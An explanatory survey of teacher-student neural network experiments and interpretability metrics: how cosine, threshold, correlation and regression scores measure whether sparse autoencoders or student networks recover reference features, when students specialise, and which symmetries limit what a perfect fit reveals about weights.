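A cosine of 0.3 can therefore be no better than chance in one experiment and well above it in another. The chance level depends far more on the number of dimensions than on the number of vectors. In 256 dimensions, doubling the dictionary from 8,192 to 16,384 entries raises it by only 0.01, and ignoring signs has the same effect because it gives every vector two chances to match. Scores are most misleading in tiny toy models. For a layer of two neurons that represents three features, three random directions score 0.61.

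The row with 128 dimensions corresponds to an experiment in the same post, which compared SAE dictionaries of 1,024 and 8,192 entries trained on one layer of a small language model. The best cosines formed two peaks, one near 1 and one near 0.3. Below 0.5, their distribution was almost identical to that of random vectors, so the entries near 0.3 had no counterpart, even a weak one, in the larger dictionary.

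An average score doesn't show whether a method recovered some neurons well and missed the rest, or matched them all about equally. Korznikov and colleagues compared 8,192 neurons with 8,192 learned vectors in 256 dimensions, and the decoder vectors of their sparse autoencoder (SAE) had a mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) of 0.465. The SAE would get that score if it recovered 30% of the neurons perfectly and matched the rest at chance level, or if its match for every neuron was mediocre. A histogram of each neuron's best cosine similarity would distinguish the two cases.

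Trained vectors often crowd into some parts of the space, so accidental matches can be better than the table's random-direction baseline suggests. The right baseline also depends on the question. With 100 inputs, two random student neurons score about 0.06 against a two-neuron teacher. If the student has learned only which plane contains the teacher's vectors, the right comparison is two random directions within that plane, which score 4/π², or about 0.41, on average. A score of 0.41 would then be evidence that the student had learned the plane, but not that its neurons had specialised.

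### How thresholds change the conclusion

Many papers report the share of units whose match score exceeds a threshold, rather than the average score. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), for example, defines a feature recovery rate as the share of reference features that at least one learned neuron matches closely enough.

The choice of threshold can decide the result. For one layer of a Gemma model, Shabalin and Piotrowski counted the neurons whose outgoing vector had a close match in a transcoder with about 32,000 features. The share was 86% at a threshold of 0.5, 78% at 0.7 and 56% at 0.9. With a million features, the shares were 97%, 93% and 85%. The gain from the larger transcoder was therefore 11 percentage points at the loosest threshold and 29 at the strictest.

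*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) has a starker example from SAEs trained on 256 planted features. Under 4% of the features passed the paper's recovery threshold of 0.95, even though the median best cosine, averaged over runs with the same settings, ranged from 0.47 to 0.73, which could suggest partial success. The paper also tested for learned vectors that merged two features and found none, so such blends don't explain the middling cosines.

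If the reference vectors are perpendicular, the squares of a learned vector's cosines with them add up to at most 1. An even blend of k reference vectors has a cosine of 1/√k with each, which is 0.707 for two and 0.577 for three. A learned vector can therefore match two reference vectors at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7, but never at one above 0.707. Shabalin and Piotrowski's usual threshold is just below this limit, so an exact blend of two neurons would narrowly count as a match for both. This probably matters little for their data, because most of their transcoders have a separate cluster of features with high cosines. But the cut-off that isolates this cluster ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 across transcoders, so no single threshold suits them all. Reporting results at several thresholds avoids this problem.

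### Correlation and regression of activations

Researchers can also run both networks on the same inputs and compare what the units do. For a learned unit with activation a and a reference unit with activation b, the correlation is

ρ(a, b) = covariance of a and b / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of b)

In the standard teacher-student experiment, correlating activations adds almost nothing to comparing weight vectors by their cosine. The covariance of two units' weighted sums equals the overlap of their weight vectors, so the correlation of the sums is exactly the cosine of those vectors. Applying the error function changes the correlation only slightly. For weight vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.707, the activations have a correlation of 0.69.

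Correlation helps identify split features. Suppose a reference feature is on for 10% of inputs, and two learned units each switch on for half of those cases. Both units could have a cosine of 1 with the feature's direction, but each one's correlation with the feature would be only 0.69. The features that Shabalin and Piotrowski matched to neurons behave somewhat like this. In one layer, the median feature fired about a third as often as its neuron.

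Neither the cosine nor the correlation of single pairs shows whether several learned units represent a reference unit together. For this, one can fit a linear regression that predicts the reference unit's activation from the activations of all learned units, and report the share of variance it explains on new inputs:

R² = 1 − (mean squared prediction error / variance of the reference activation)

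The two halves of the split feature add up to the original, so R² is 1. Regression also distinguishes two kinds of blend that both have an MMCS of 0.707. If both student neurons compute B₁ + B₂, the difference between the teacher's neurons is lost, and R² for each teacher neuron's weighted sum is 0.5. If one student neuron computes B₁ + B₂ and the other B₁ − B₂, adding or subtracting their weighted sums recovers the teacher's, so R² is 1.

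A high R² shows that the information is present, but not that the student has units devoted to it. A layer of linear neurons with random weights would score 1 for every teacher neuron's weighted sum if it had at least as many neurons as inputs. Regression therefore needs a baseline as much as MMCS does. In a test by Shabalin and Piotrowski, a student with 2,560 neurons imitated a language-model layer with 10,240. The median R² was 0.86 for teacher neurons with a close match among the student's neurons, and still 0.53 for those the student didn't seem to represent at all.

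### When weights and activations disagree

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares features from two SAEs and finds that, for similar features, weight-based and activation-based similarity mostly agree. It uses only weight-based similarity because comparing weights takes less compute. When the two kinds of score disagree, the cause is usually the inputs, the firing threshold or how the student divides the computation among its units.

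Inputs that vary together can make the activation score much higher than the weight score. Suppose two input entries are always equal, and one neuron uses only the first while another uses only the second. Their weights have a cosine of 0, but their activations have a correlation of 1. The neurons are interchangeable on this data but not on data where the entries differ. A match based on activations therefore holds only for inputs like those in the test.

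Inputs of unequal size can instead make a small error in the weights cause a large error in behaviour, so that the correlation is low although the cosine is high. Suppose the reference neuron has weights (1, 0) and the learned neuron has weights (0.9, 0.44), so their cosine is 0.9. If the second input's standard deviation is ten times the first's, it dominates the learned neuron's activation, and the correlation drops to about 0.2. A low correlation despite matching directions can also mean that the learned unit has a higher firing threshold, as with a split feature, and so responds to only some of the cases that activate the reference unit.

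A low weight score can also mean that the student has spread a teacher neuron's function over several of its own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced this for teacher neuron 4300, which fires on opening brackets in parenthetical asides. The highest cosine similarity between it and any student neuron was 0.256, well above the chance level of about 0.07 for a layer of this size but far from a match. One student neuron fires on opening brackets before citations, and its activation correlates at 0.39 with the teacher neuron's. But its outgoing vector is almost unrelated to the teacher neuron's, and its contribution along the teacher neuron's direction has the wrong sign (−6.2, compared with +1.8 for the student as a whole).

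Other punctuation neurons, including ones for dashes, commas and digits, make up for this. Each is only weakly aligned with neuron 4300, but together they move the student's output in the right direction at roughly the right times. The dash neuron does this for several other teacher neurons too. Neuron 4300 therefore counts as lost under a score based on matching weights but as at least partly preserved under one based on the output. Both scores are correct, because the student reproduces much of the neuron's effect without having a neuron for it.

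## When a trained student specialises

A student can match its teacher poorly because training stopped too early. Saad and Solla's three-neuron student specialised only after a long plateau, during which each of its neurons overlapped about equally with all three teacher neurons. Researchers disagree about what determines whether students with surplus neurons specialise at all, partly because they define specialisation differently.

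### From the plateau to separate neurons

The plateau arises because the student's hidden neurons are interchangeable. If they start out nearly alike, gradient descent changes them in nearly the same way, so they stay nearly alike. This balance is unstable. If one student neuron has a slightly larger overlap with B₁ than with the other teacher vectors, further training enlarges the difference. Saad and Solla calculated that, for small learning rates, the difference grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) each time α, the number of examples divided by N, increases by τ/η, where

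τ = (π/2K) √((2K − 1)(2K + 1)³)

For K = 3, τ is about 21.7, so with their learning rate of 0.1, growth by each factor of e takes 217N examples. Their simulation started from overlaps of at most 10⁻¹², and growth from there to 0.1 takes about 25 such factors, or roughly 5,500N examples. Ordinary random weights give initial overlaps of about 1/√N, which is 0.04 for 784 inputs, so the plateau should be much shorter. Goldt and colleagues still saw a long plateau with 784 inputs and four teacher neurons.

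The error is a poor guide to when specialisation begins. At first, a student neuron's overlap with one teacher neuron rises by a small amount r, and its overlaps with the K − 1 others fall by r/(K − 1) each. To first order, these changes cancel in the error formula, so the error stays flat while R − S, the difference between the main overlap and the others, grows. The student neurons' overlaps with one another start to fall later still.

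A smaller learning rate lengthens the plateau proportionally, but a rate that is too large prevents the student from copying the teacher exactly. For a student and teacher with three neurons each, Goldt and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of about 1.6. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, found that students take longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's weight vectors are similar to one another. With natural gradient descent, which measures a training step by how much it changes the network's output, the plateau disappeared in the limit of a low learning rate.

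If the student trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, the size of that set plays a similar role to training time. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr found that specialisation begins only once the set reaches a critical size, and they traced this threshold to the same symmetry.

If the teacher's neurons differ in importance, the student learns them one after another, starting with the most important. *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (Tian, 2019) tested this with a teacher of 20 ReLU neurons whose output weights decreased from the first neuron to the last. A teacher neuron counted as recovered if its activation correlated above 0.95 with that of some student neuron. The student soon recovered the neurons with large output weights, but those with small weights remained unrecovered for a long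 time. A test on a half-trained student would therefore mainly miss the teacher neurons that contribute least to the output.

### What counts as specialisation

Tian proves that under certain conditions, including a near-zero gradient on every training example, each teacher neuron has at least one ε-aligned counterpart in the student. He does not prove that training brings the gradients this close to zero. Two neurons are ε-aligned if the sine of the angle between their weight vectors and the difference between their biases (constants added to their weighted sums) are both at most ε. Several student neurons may align with the same teacher neuron.

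The stricter definition allows only one copy of each teacher neuron and requires the surplus neurons to fall silent. Jarvis and colleagues take it from Goldt and colleagues and measure it with an entropy. If qᵢ is neuron i's share of the total squared length of the student's weight vectors, then

H = −Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ

The entropy is 0 if one neuron has all the weight and ln K if all K neurons have equal shares. Jarvis and colleagues calculate similar entropies from the output weights and from both layers together, because the weights in either layer can stop a neuron from contributing to the output.

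The definitions give different answers in simple cases. Suppose the teacher has two neurons with perpendicular weight vectors, B₁ and B₂, of length 1, and the student has four neurons with error-function activations. C is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to both teacher vectors. Output weights are 1 unless the table gives another value.

| Student's weight vectors | A copy of every teacher neuron? | One copy each, the rest silent? | Entropy of the vectors |
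|---|---|---|---|
| B₁, B₂, 0, 0 | yes | yes | 0.69 |
| B₁, B₁, B₂, B₂ (output weights ½) | yes | no | 1.39 |
| B₁, B₂, C, −C | yes | in effect | 1.39 |
| B₁ + B₂, four times | no | no | 1.39 |
| B₁, 0, 0, 0 | no | no | 0 |

In the third row, the last two neurons are active but always cancel, because the error function is odd. *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (2019) reports that, in practice, a three-neuron student shut one neuron down, while a five-neuron student developed pairs of neurons with exactly opposite weights. Judging by the diagonal of Q alone, these paired neurons would seem to contribute to the output.

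Entropy does not compare the student with the teacher. It gives duplicates and blends the same value, and it gives the student that missed B₂ the best value. Jarvis and colleagues avoid the last problem in their systematic test by using a teacher with a single neuron, but R is necessary for larger teachers.

Tian's looser definition is usually enough for testing an interpretability method. If every teacher neuron has a copy in the student, an accurate method should find these copies, although its output will also include any duplicates.

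### Activation functions and surplus neurons

In Goldt and colleagues' experiment with five-neuron students, the output weights stayed at 1. This largely explains why the error-function student specialised while the ReLU student spread the computation across all its neurons. If a student already has a copy of B₁, a second full copy would double that neuron's contribution to the output, so the surplus neurons have to switch off or cancel out. With the error function, two half-length copies also give the wrong output. For a weighted sum of 2, they total 1.37, while the teacher neuron gives 0.95. With ReLU, two half-length copies add up to exactly the right output, so a ReLU student has many exact solutions in which every neuron is active. Goldt and colleagues give a similar reason, which is that a sum of ReLU neurons is much easier to rewrite with a different number of neurons.

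Silence also has a cost if the teacher's outputs contain noise. The surplus neurons have nothing to learn, so they pick up fluctuations from the noise. For a small learning rate, Goldt and colleagues found a final error of

(σ²η/2π)(L + M/√3)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and L = K − M is the number of surplus neurons. With a two-neuron teacher, a five-neuron student ends up with 3.6 times the error of a two-neuron student.

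When Goldt and colleagues also trained the output weights, surplus error-function neurons became duplicates instead of becoming inactive, and the duplicates' output weights added up to the teacher's. The student averaged several noisy estimates of each teacher neuron, so wider students had lower error. Large students sometimes got stuck with their neurons divided unevenly among the teacher's. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) likewise finds that every student neuron copies a teacher neuron if the outputs are suitably rescaled. The one-to-one match between student and teacher neurons, with surplus neurons inactive, therefore depends on fixed output weights as well as on the error function.

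The ReLU result is also limited in scope. According to *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques* (2019), ReLU students with more neurons than the teacher learn differently from students with S-shaped activation functions. But in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (2019), ReLU students specialise when they have as many neurons as the teacher, and the paper's theory predicts less delay than for S-shaped functions.

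Tian found specialisation, in his sense, even in ReLU students with many surplus neurons. He trained students with one to ten times as many neurons as a ten-neuron teacher, from 32 random starting points. Student neurons that matched a teacher neuron well ended up with large output weights, and the rest ended up with small ones. Students as wide as the teacher could have fitted it perfectly but got stuck despite long training, whereas wider students recovered more teacher neurons. Tian saw the same benefit of width with a convolutional teacher trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

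Goldt and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights as well as the activation function. Their error-function students started with weights of standard deviation 1, while their ReLU students started with weights of variance 1/√N, which for 784 inputs means a standard deviation of 0.19. Their experiment doesn't show how much of the contrast came from this fivefold difference.

### Initial weights and the race between pathways

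Jarvis and colleagues argue that whether a student specialises depends mainly on its initial weights. By choosing these weights carefully, they trained a ReLU student with sparse overlap matrices and an error-function student with dense ones, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Two selected runs show that either outcome is possible with either activation function, but not how common each outcome is. The dense error-function student is less surprising than the specialised ReLU student, because Goldt and colleagues had already obtained a dense Q with error-function neurons by training the output weights.

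The systematic test used a one-neuron teacher and a two-neuron student. Jarvis and colleagues set the student's initial output weights to r cos θ and r sin θ, so the weights are r and 0 at θ = 0 and equal at θ = 45°. They varied θ, r and the spread of the first-layer weights. For both activation functions, the asymmetry set by θ had the strongest effect on whether the student specialised, though the sizes of the weights also mattered.

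To explain this, Jarvis and colleagues analysed a simpler network with two linear hidden neurons. Its output is h₁(w₁·x) + h₂(w₂·x), where each h is an output weight and each w is a vector of input weights. The target is a linear function of x, so either neuron could produce it alone. They treat the neurons as two pathways racing to fit the data. If one finishes before the other has begun to learn, no error remains to train the second, which stays inactive. If both learn at the same time, both contribute to the output.

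A pathway's speed depends on the imbalance between its output and input weights:

λ = h² − |w|²

Training doesn't change λ if the steps are small. For an input x with remaining error e, gradient descent adds ηe(w·x) to h and ηehx to w. Both h² and |w|² then grow by about 2ηeh(w·x), so their difference stays the same. The initial weights therefore fix λ for the whole of training. The formula for the learning rate of a pathway is

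k = √(4s² + λ²d²)

Here s is the strength of the correlation between input and target, and d is the variance of the inputs. Jarvis and colleagues scale the inputs so that d = 1, which makes s the length of the target's weight vector. When a pathway learns alone, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−kηt) towards the end of training, where t is the number of passes through the data and this e is the base of natural logarithms. For s = 1, k is 2 without imbalance, 2.8 for λ = 2 and 10.2 for λ = 10.

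Imbalance makes an even bigger difference at the start. In a pathway with tiny weights in both layers, each layer's updates are proportional to the other layer's weights, so neither layer moves much. A large output weight gets the input weights moving immediately. The case of a single input and a target weight of 1 can be solved exactly:

| Pathway 1 at the start (h, w) | Pathway 2 at the start (h, w) | Final share of the output |
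|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01 | 80% and 20% |
| 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 | 99.96% and 0.04% |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 50% and 50% |

In the first row, neither pathway has any imbalance. All the weights grow by the same factor, so a head start of two to one leads to a division of four to one. In the second row, pathway 1 fits the target before the weights of pathway 2 have grown much beyond double their initial size. Giving both pathways the same imbalance removes the advantage.

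Jarvis and colleagues mapped this effect in a phase diagram, with imbalances of up to 100 for the faster pathway and 20 for the slower. For each pair of values, they calculated the closest the slower pathway came to starting. They counted the network as specialised if that pathway was always at least one pass through the data away from starting. There was a clear transition, with more imbalance in the faster pathway leading to specialisation and more in the slower pathway hindering it.

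This theory explains why surplus neurons can stay silent. It explains less about why each active neuron settles on one particular teacher neuron, because the target it considers has only one direction to learn. With several directions, a linear network could divide them among its neurons in many equivalent ways, which is why Tian says that specialisation does not happen in linear networks. In the nonlinear case, the evidence that initial weights matter comes from the simulations.

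### Tests on autoencoders and on a second task

Jarvis and colleagues also tested the idea on a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each input into a few numbers, called latents, and reconstructs the input from them. They used 3DShapes, a set of artificial images with known factors such as shape and colour, and checked whether each latent represented a single factor, which is called disentanglement. In the encoder, the half of the network that compresses the input, they multiplied the usual initial weights by a gain g in the first layers and by 1/g in the last layer. They tried gains from 0.3 to 3, with four runs for each.

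Smaller gains gave higher disentanglement scores, while the reconstruction error hardly changed. In the examples shown, a latent from a model with gain 0.3 controlled one factor, while a latent from a model with gain 2 mixed several. This supports the theory's prediction that large output weights relative to input weights favour specialisation. However, several layers had gain g and only one had 1/g to compensate, so a small gain also reduced the encoder's initial output, and this difference in overall size could account for part of the effect.

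Jarvis and colleagues control for this better in their experiment with SAEs. They trained a VAE with 16 latents on MNIST, then trained SAEs with 2,048 hidden neurons on those latents, some with the usual penalty on hidden activity and some without. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.001/v in the encoder and 0.001v in the decoder, so raising v increased the imbalance without changing the product of the two standard deviations. They counted how many of the 60,000 images each neuron responded to and averaged the results over ten runs.

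As v increased, the neurons of the SAE without a penalty responded to far fewer images, while the ordinary SAE's sparsity didn't change. Initial weights can therefore produce sparse activity without a penalty, but they seem to matter little for sparsity once the loss rewards it directly. The experiment had no reference features, so it couldn't show whether the sparser neurons were also more accurate.

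Students with equally small errors can also behave differently in later training. Jarvis and colleagues trained students on a second teacher while penalising changes to the weights that had mattered for the first. A specialised student had a spare neuron for the new task, and with penalty strengths of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ it did well on both tasks. In an unspecialised student, both neurons mattered equally for the first task. A strong penalty then prevented the student from learning the second task, and a weak one let it forget the first.

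### When a network fits without learning features

In all of these experiments, the hidden neurons' weights change substantially during training. Researchers call this the feature-learning or rich regime. In the lazy regime, a network fits its targets while its hidden neurons' weights stay close to their random starting values.

Very wide networks can do this because each neuron has to contribute so little. Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden neurons with activations of around 1 and output weights of +0.01 or −0.01. Shifting each activation by just 0.01 in the right direction raises the output for an input by 1, since 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. With two neurons and output weights of ±0.71, each activation would have to shift by about 0.71. Goldt and colleagues describe infinitely wide networks in this regime as effectively performing kernel regression, meaning the networks fit the data with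 a fixed set of features. The researchers avoid this regime by studying students with few hidden neurons.

Besides width, large input weights relative to output weights push a network towards lazy learning, according to work that Jarvis and colleagues cite. They therefore study only pathways with larger output weights, even though λ is squared in the formula for k, so its sign makes no difference there. In the SAE experiment, they started the VAE from very small weights to keep it in the feature-learning regime.

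The random feature model is the extreme case of lazy training: it freezes the hidden layer at random weights and trains only the output weights. *Online Learning for the Random Feature Model in the Student-Teacher Framework* (2023) studies such students when they have at least as many hidden neurons as their teacher. With enough random neurons, the output weights can combine them into a good approximation of the teacher, even though no hidden neuron has learned anything about the teacher.

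A small error is therefore no evidence that a student contains its teacher's features. With 100 inputs and 3,200 hidden neurons, a fully lazy student would have a mean-max cosine similarity of about 0.35, the chance level, however small its error. Readable labels for its neurons would also be weak evidence, since every random neuron has some inputs that activate it most, and a person may find something those inputs have in common.

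Comparing the hidden weights before and after training helps to detect this problem. If the weights have barely changed, the neurons mostly reflect the random start, and a second run from different initial weights should produce different neurons. Even a large change does not show that the student has specialised, because student neurons on the plateau have already turned towards the teacher's vectors without separating from one another.

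## What a perfect fit guarantees about the weights

The museum student matched its teacher on every input without containing any of the teacher's neurons, which was possible because its neurons were linear. With curved activation functions, a student that matches perfectly usually has to contain every teacher neuron, apart from a short list of changes that don't affect the output. Mathematicians call these changes symmetries, and they call a network identifiable if its input-output behaviour determines its weights up to such symmetries.

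### Changes that leave the output the same

In the examples below, g is the activation function, the number in front of g is an output weight, and the number inside g is an incoming weight.

| Symmetry | Activation functions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | any | 3g(2x) + 5g(x) = 5g(x) + 3g(2x) |
| Sign | odd functions, such as erf and tanh | 3g(2x) = −3g(−2x) |
| Scaling | ReLU | 3g(2x) = 6g(x) |
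| Duplication | any | 3g(2x) = g(2x) + 2g(2x) |
| Cancelling group | any | 4g(7x) − 4g(7x) = 0 |

Scaling a ReLU neuron that has a bias must multiply the bias by the same positive number as the incoming weights (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, 2026).

Duplication and cancelling groups require surplus neurons. The incoming weight in a cancelling group is arbitrary, so the 7 in the table could be any number. A single neuron with an output weight of zero also counts as a cancelling group.

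Identifiability has long been established for some networks without surplus neurons. According to *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), Fefferman gave conditions in 1994 under which a tanh network's output determines its architecture and weights, up to the standard symmetries. The 2026 paper shows that identifiable weight settings exist for ReLU networks whose input and hidden layers all have a width of at least two, but not that every setting is identifiable.

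### Copies and cancelling groups

Most teacher-student experiments use students with more neurons than the teacher. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved that, under certain assumptions, such a student with zero loss must have, for each teacher neuron, one or more neurons with the same incoming weight vector, and their output weights must add up to the teacher neuron's. Any remaining student neurons must form groups whose contributions to the output sum to zero.

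The theorem has four assumptions:

- Both networks have one hidden layer and no biases, and the student's output weights can vary.
- The student matches the teacher over a distribution of inputs that covers the whole input space, so a finite data set is not enough.
- The teacher has the fewest neurons that can produce its outputs, and no other network of that size produces them, except by reordering the neurons.
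- The activation function has derivatives of every order and is not zero at zero. Infinitely many of its even-order derivatives and infinitely many of its odd-order derivatives are also nonzero there.

A short argument explains the last assumption. Subtracting the teacher's output from the student's and grouping the neurons that share a weight vector leaves a sum of terms A g(v·x), one for each distinct weight vector v, where A is the student's total output weight for v minus the teacher's. With zero loss, this sum is zero for every x. The theorem follows if every A must then be zero.

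Along any straight line x = tu through the origin, every derivative of the sum at t = 0 must be zero. The nth derivative is the nth derivative of g at zero times the sum of the terms A cⁿ, where c = v·u. The sum of the terms A cⁿ must therefore be zero for every n at which g has a nonzero derivative at zero. For large n, the term with the largest |c| outgrows the others, so its A must be zero. Removing that term and repeating the argument shows that the remaining A's are zero too.

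Opposite weight vectors c and −c need extra care because their terms grow equally fast with n. For even n, the two A's must add up to zero, and for odd n they must be equal, so both are zero. This argument requires g to have infinitely many nonzero derivatives of even order and infinitely many of odd order. A neuron whose weight vector is zero contributes only the constant A g(0), so g(0) must also be nonzero.

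Many common activation functions fail these conditions. The error function and tanh are odd, so all their even-order derivatives at zero vanish. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an odd function plus ½, so its even-order derivatives at zero vanish from the second onward. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is an even function plus x/2, so its odd-order derivatives at zero vanish from the third onward. ReLU has no derivative at zero. In this form, the theorem therefore doesn't cover Saad and Solla's networks, which use the error function.

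Şimşek and colleagues tested it with an activation function that adds a softplus and a sigmoid, which satisfies the conditions. They trained 50 students with ten neurons each on a four-neuron teacher, and all of them reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 student neurons was a copy of a teacher neuron or part of a cancelling group. Of these, 34 had an output weight of zero and 54 formed cancelling pairs. Such students are specialised in Tian's looser sense, but not necessarily in the stricter one.

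### Biases and common activation functions

*Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) extends the list of possible student neurons to networks with biases, limited input ranges and the usual activation functions. A constant neuron has zero incoming weights, so it adds the same amount for every input: its output weight times g(b), where b is its bias. Another constant neuron or a bias in the next layer has to cancel this amount. If the loss is only nearly zero, the student may also contain neurons whose curved or bent part lies outside the range of the inputs, so they act as constants or linear functions on all the data.

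For tanh and the sigmoid, a copy can have weights with flipped signs. With the sigmoid, g(−z) = 1 − g(z), so a sign-flipped copy also needs a constant correction.

ReLU, softplus, GELU and SiLU permit less obvious combinations. Apart from a constant in the case of softplus, each of these functions is a linear function plus an even one, and they all satisfy

g(z) − g(−z) = z

Two neurons with opposite weights and biases can therefore combine into a linear function, and several such pairs can cancel one another. For example, with ReLU,

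g(x₁) − g(−x₁) + g(x₂) − g(−x₂) − g(x₁ + x₂) + g(−x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂) = 0

All six neurons respond to inputs, and each has a simple description, such as "x₁ is positive". Together they contribute nothing to the output.

The same identity can reverse neurons that do contribute. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) gives this pair of three-neuron networks:

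network 1: g(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + g(−x₁ − 1) + g(−x₂ − 1) − 6

network 2: g(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + g(x₁ + 1) + g(x₂ + 1) − 10

Networks 1 and 2 give the same output for every input. For example, both give −6 when x₁ = x₂ = 0 and −4 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. Each neuron in network 2 is the reverse of one in network 1. Reversing a single ReLU neuron would change the output by a linear term, but here the three linear terms add up to a constant, which the output bias offsets.

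Suppose network 1 is the teacher and network 2 is a student that matches it perfectly. The teacher's first neuron fires when x₁ + x₂ is above 2, and the student's fires when x₁ + x₂ is below 2, so accurate descriptions of the two neurons would be opposites. MMCS is 0.71 if it includes signs and 1 if it ignores them. A score that ignores signs is therefore the better test of whether a ReLU student has found the teacher's weight vectors, although it doesn't show when the neurons fire.

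According to Martinelli and colleagues, zero loss determines a neuron's incoming weight vector if the activation function has no symmetry. For tanh, the sigmoid, softplus, GELU and SiLU, it determines the vector up to its sign. For ReLU, both the sign and the length of the vector are arbitrary.

### A theorem for small gradients

Tian's theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer doesn't require exactly zero loss or infinitely many examples. A ReLU neuron is linear on either side of its boundary, the set of inputs for which its weighted sum plus bias is zero. The teacher's output therefore has a kink along each neuron's boundary, and a student needs a neuron with the same boundary to reproduce that kink. Most of Tian's conditions ensure that the training examples reveal the kinks:

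- No two teacher neurons are nearly aligned.
- Enough examples lie near each teacher neuron's boundary, and no narrow band around a plane contains too many of the examples.
- Some student neuron is active on at least a share κ of the examples near the teacher neuron's boundary. The theorem also uses α, the inner product of the two neurons' output weights.
- The training set also contains copies of each example, shifted slightly up and down in every input entry.
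- On every example, the gradient at the student's hidden neurons is at most αε / (5(K + M)^(3/2) √N), where K and M are the numbers of student and teacher neurons and N is the number of input entries.

Some student neuron is then aligned with the teacher neuron to within ε, though this can be true only up to sign. In the pair of three-neuron networks, the student's gradient is zero on every input, yet every student neuron has the signs of its weights and biases reversed.

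The required number of examples, before adding the shifted copies, grows in proportion to (K + M)^(5/2) N² / (εκ). Each example needs 2N copies, so the full training set grows with N³. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so each would need 1,568 copies, and the 60,000 training images would become 94 million.

The limit on the gradient is also strict. With 50 neurons in total, 100 input entries, α = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 0.000006. In a network with one output, the gradient at an active hidden neuron is the output error times the neuron's output weight. So if the output weights are 1, the student's output can be off by at most about 0.000006 on any example that activates one of its hidden neurons.

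An experimenter who knows the teacher's weights can use fewer examples by shifting only those near a boundary, and only along the teacher's weight vectors. The number required then grows with N instead of N², and the limit on the gradient no longer shrinks with N. In Tian's experiments, students trained on such data had much lower errors on new inputs when examples were scarce. This method can't be used to recover an unknown network, but it could help to produce specialised students for testing an interpretability method.

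For deeper ReLU networks, Tian proves alignment only in the lowest hidden layer, and the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with depth. In his experiments, four-layer student networks specialised in every hidden layer, with the closest matches in the lowest one.

### Directions absent from the data

Even a perfect fit can't determine weights that no training input uses. Suppose the third entry of every input is zero, and a teacher neuron has the weight vector (1, 0, 0). A student neuron with the vector (1, 0, 1) behaves identically on all the data, although the cosine similarity of the two vectors is only 0.71. Gradient descent leaves the third weight at its random starting value, because each update adds a multiple of the input to the weight vector.

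*Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result for inputs confined to a subspace. If the gradient is zero, each teacher neuron that meets Tian's visibility condition has a student counterpart whose weight vector points the same way within that subspace. The part of the student's vector outside the subspace is arbitrary. The paper also gives a version for small gradients and inputs that vary a little in every direction. In that version, the guarantee is weaker for weights in directions where the inputs vary less.

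A low cosine can therefore come from weights that the training data never constrained. Projecting both vectors onto the input subspace before comparing them removes this effect. Correlating activations on the training data can instead miss a difference between the vectors, as in the example, where the correlation is 1. Yang and colleagues suggest revealing the difference with inputs from outside the subspace, for instance by adding noise.

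They conjecture that these unconstrained weights help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that cause large errors. In their experiments, students whose neurons correlated more strongly with the teacher's were also more robust to such changes. This fits the conjecture but doesn't establish the cause.

### Rebuilding a teacher from its students

Expand-and-Cluster is a method by Martinelli and colleagues for recovering an unknown teacher from its outputs. Trained students rarely reach exactly zero loss, so their copies of teacher neurons are only approximate and hard to tell from surplus neurons. But a teacher neuron should have a copy in every student, whereas surplus neurons should end up with different weights each time. The method looks for neurons that recur, a test that researchers also apply to SAEs and transcoders. It has four steps:

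1. Find a hidden-layer width at which students reach almost zero loss.
2. Train several students of that width from different random starting weights.
3. Pool the incoming weight vectors of all the students' hidden neurons and group similar ones into clusters. Discard clusters that are too small compared with the number of students, and clusters whose vectors point in clearly different directions.
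4. Replace each remaining cluster with one neuron, normally taken from the student with the lowest loss, and train the resulting network a little further.

If the activation function permits sign-reversed copies of vectors, the method gives them a common sign before clustering. For ReLU, it compares only the vectors' directions. It rebuilds deeper networks one layer at a time and trains new students after each layer, because the students' higher layers match the teacher's only at extremely low losses.

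The students have to be wider than the teacher because narrow ones get stuck. Martinelli and colleagues trained 20 four-neuron students on a four-neuron teacher, and none reached zero loss. The method rebuilt the same teacher exactly from students with at least eight neurons. Şimşek and colleagues explain the benefit of width by counting solutions. As a student gets wider, the sets of weights with zero loss eventually outnumber those at which the symmetries can stall training. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* adds that overparameterisation makes perfect solutions more likely near typical starting weights.

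Martinelli and colleagues tested the method on 150 artificial teachers with 2, 4 or 8 hidden neurons and between 2 and 32 inputs. Randomly drawn weight vectors tend to be almost perpendicular, which makes a teacher easy to learn, so the researchers built teachers with many parallel boundaries and checkerboard-like outputs. The method recovered 118 of the 150 when the students were four times as wide as their teachers. It found the right number of neurons in 111 of these and up to four too many in the other seven. Recovery became harder as the number of teacher neurons per input increased. Some failures may reflect limited training time, because even the hardest teachers could be learned with wider students and longer training.

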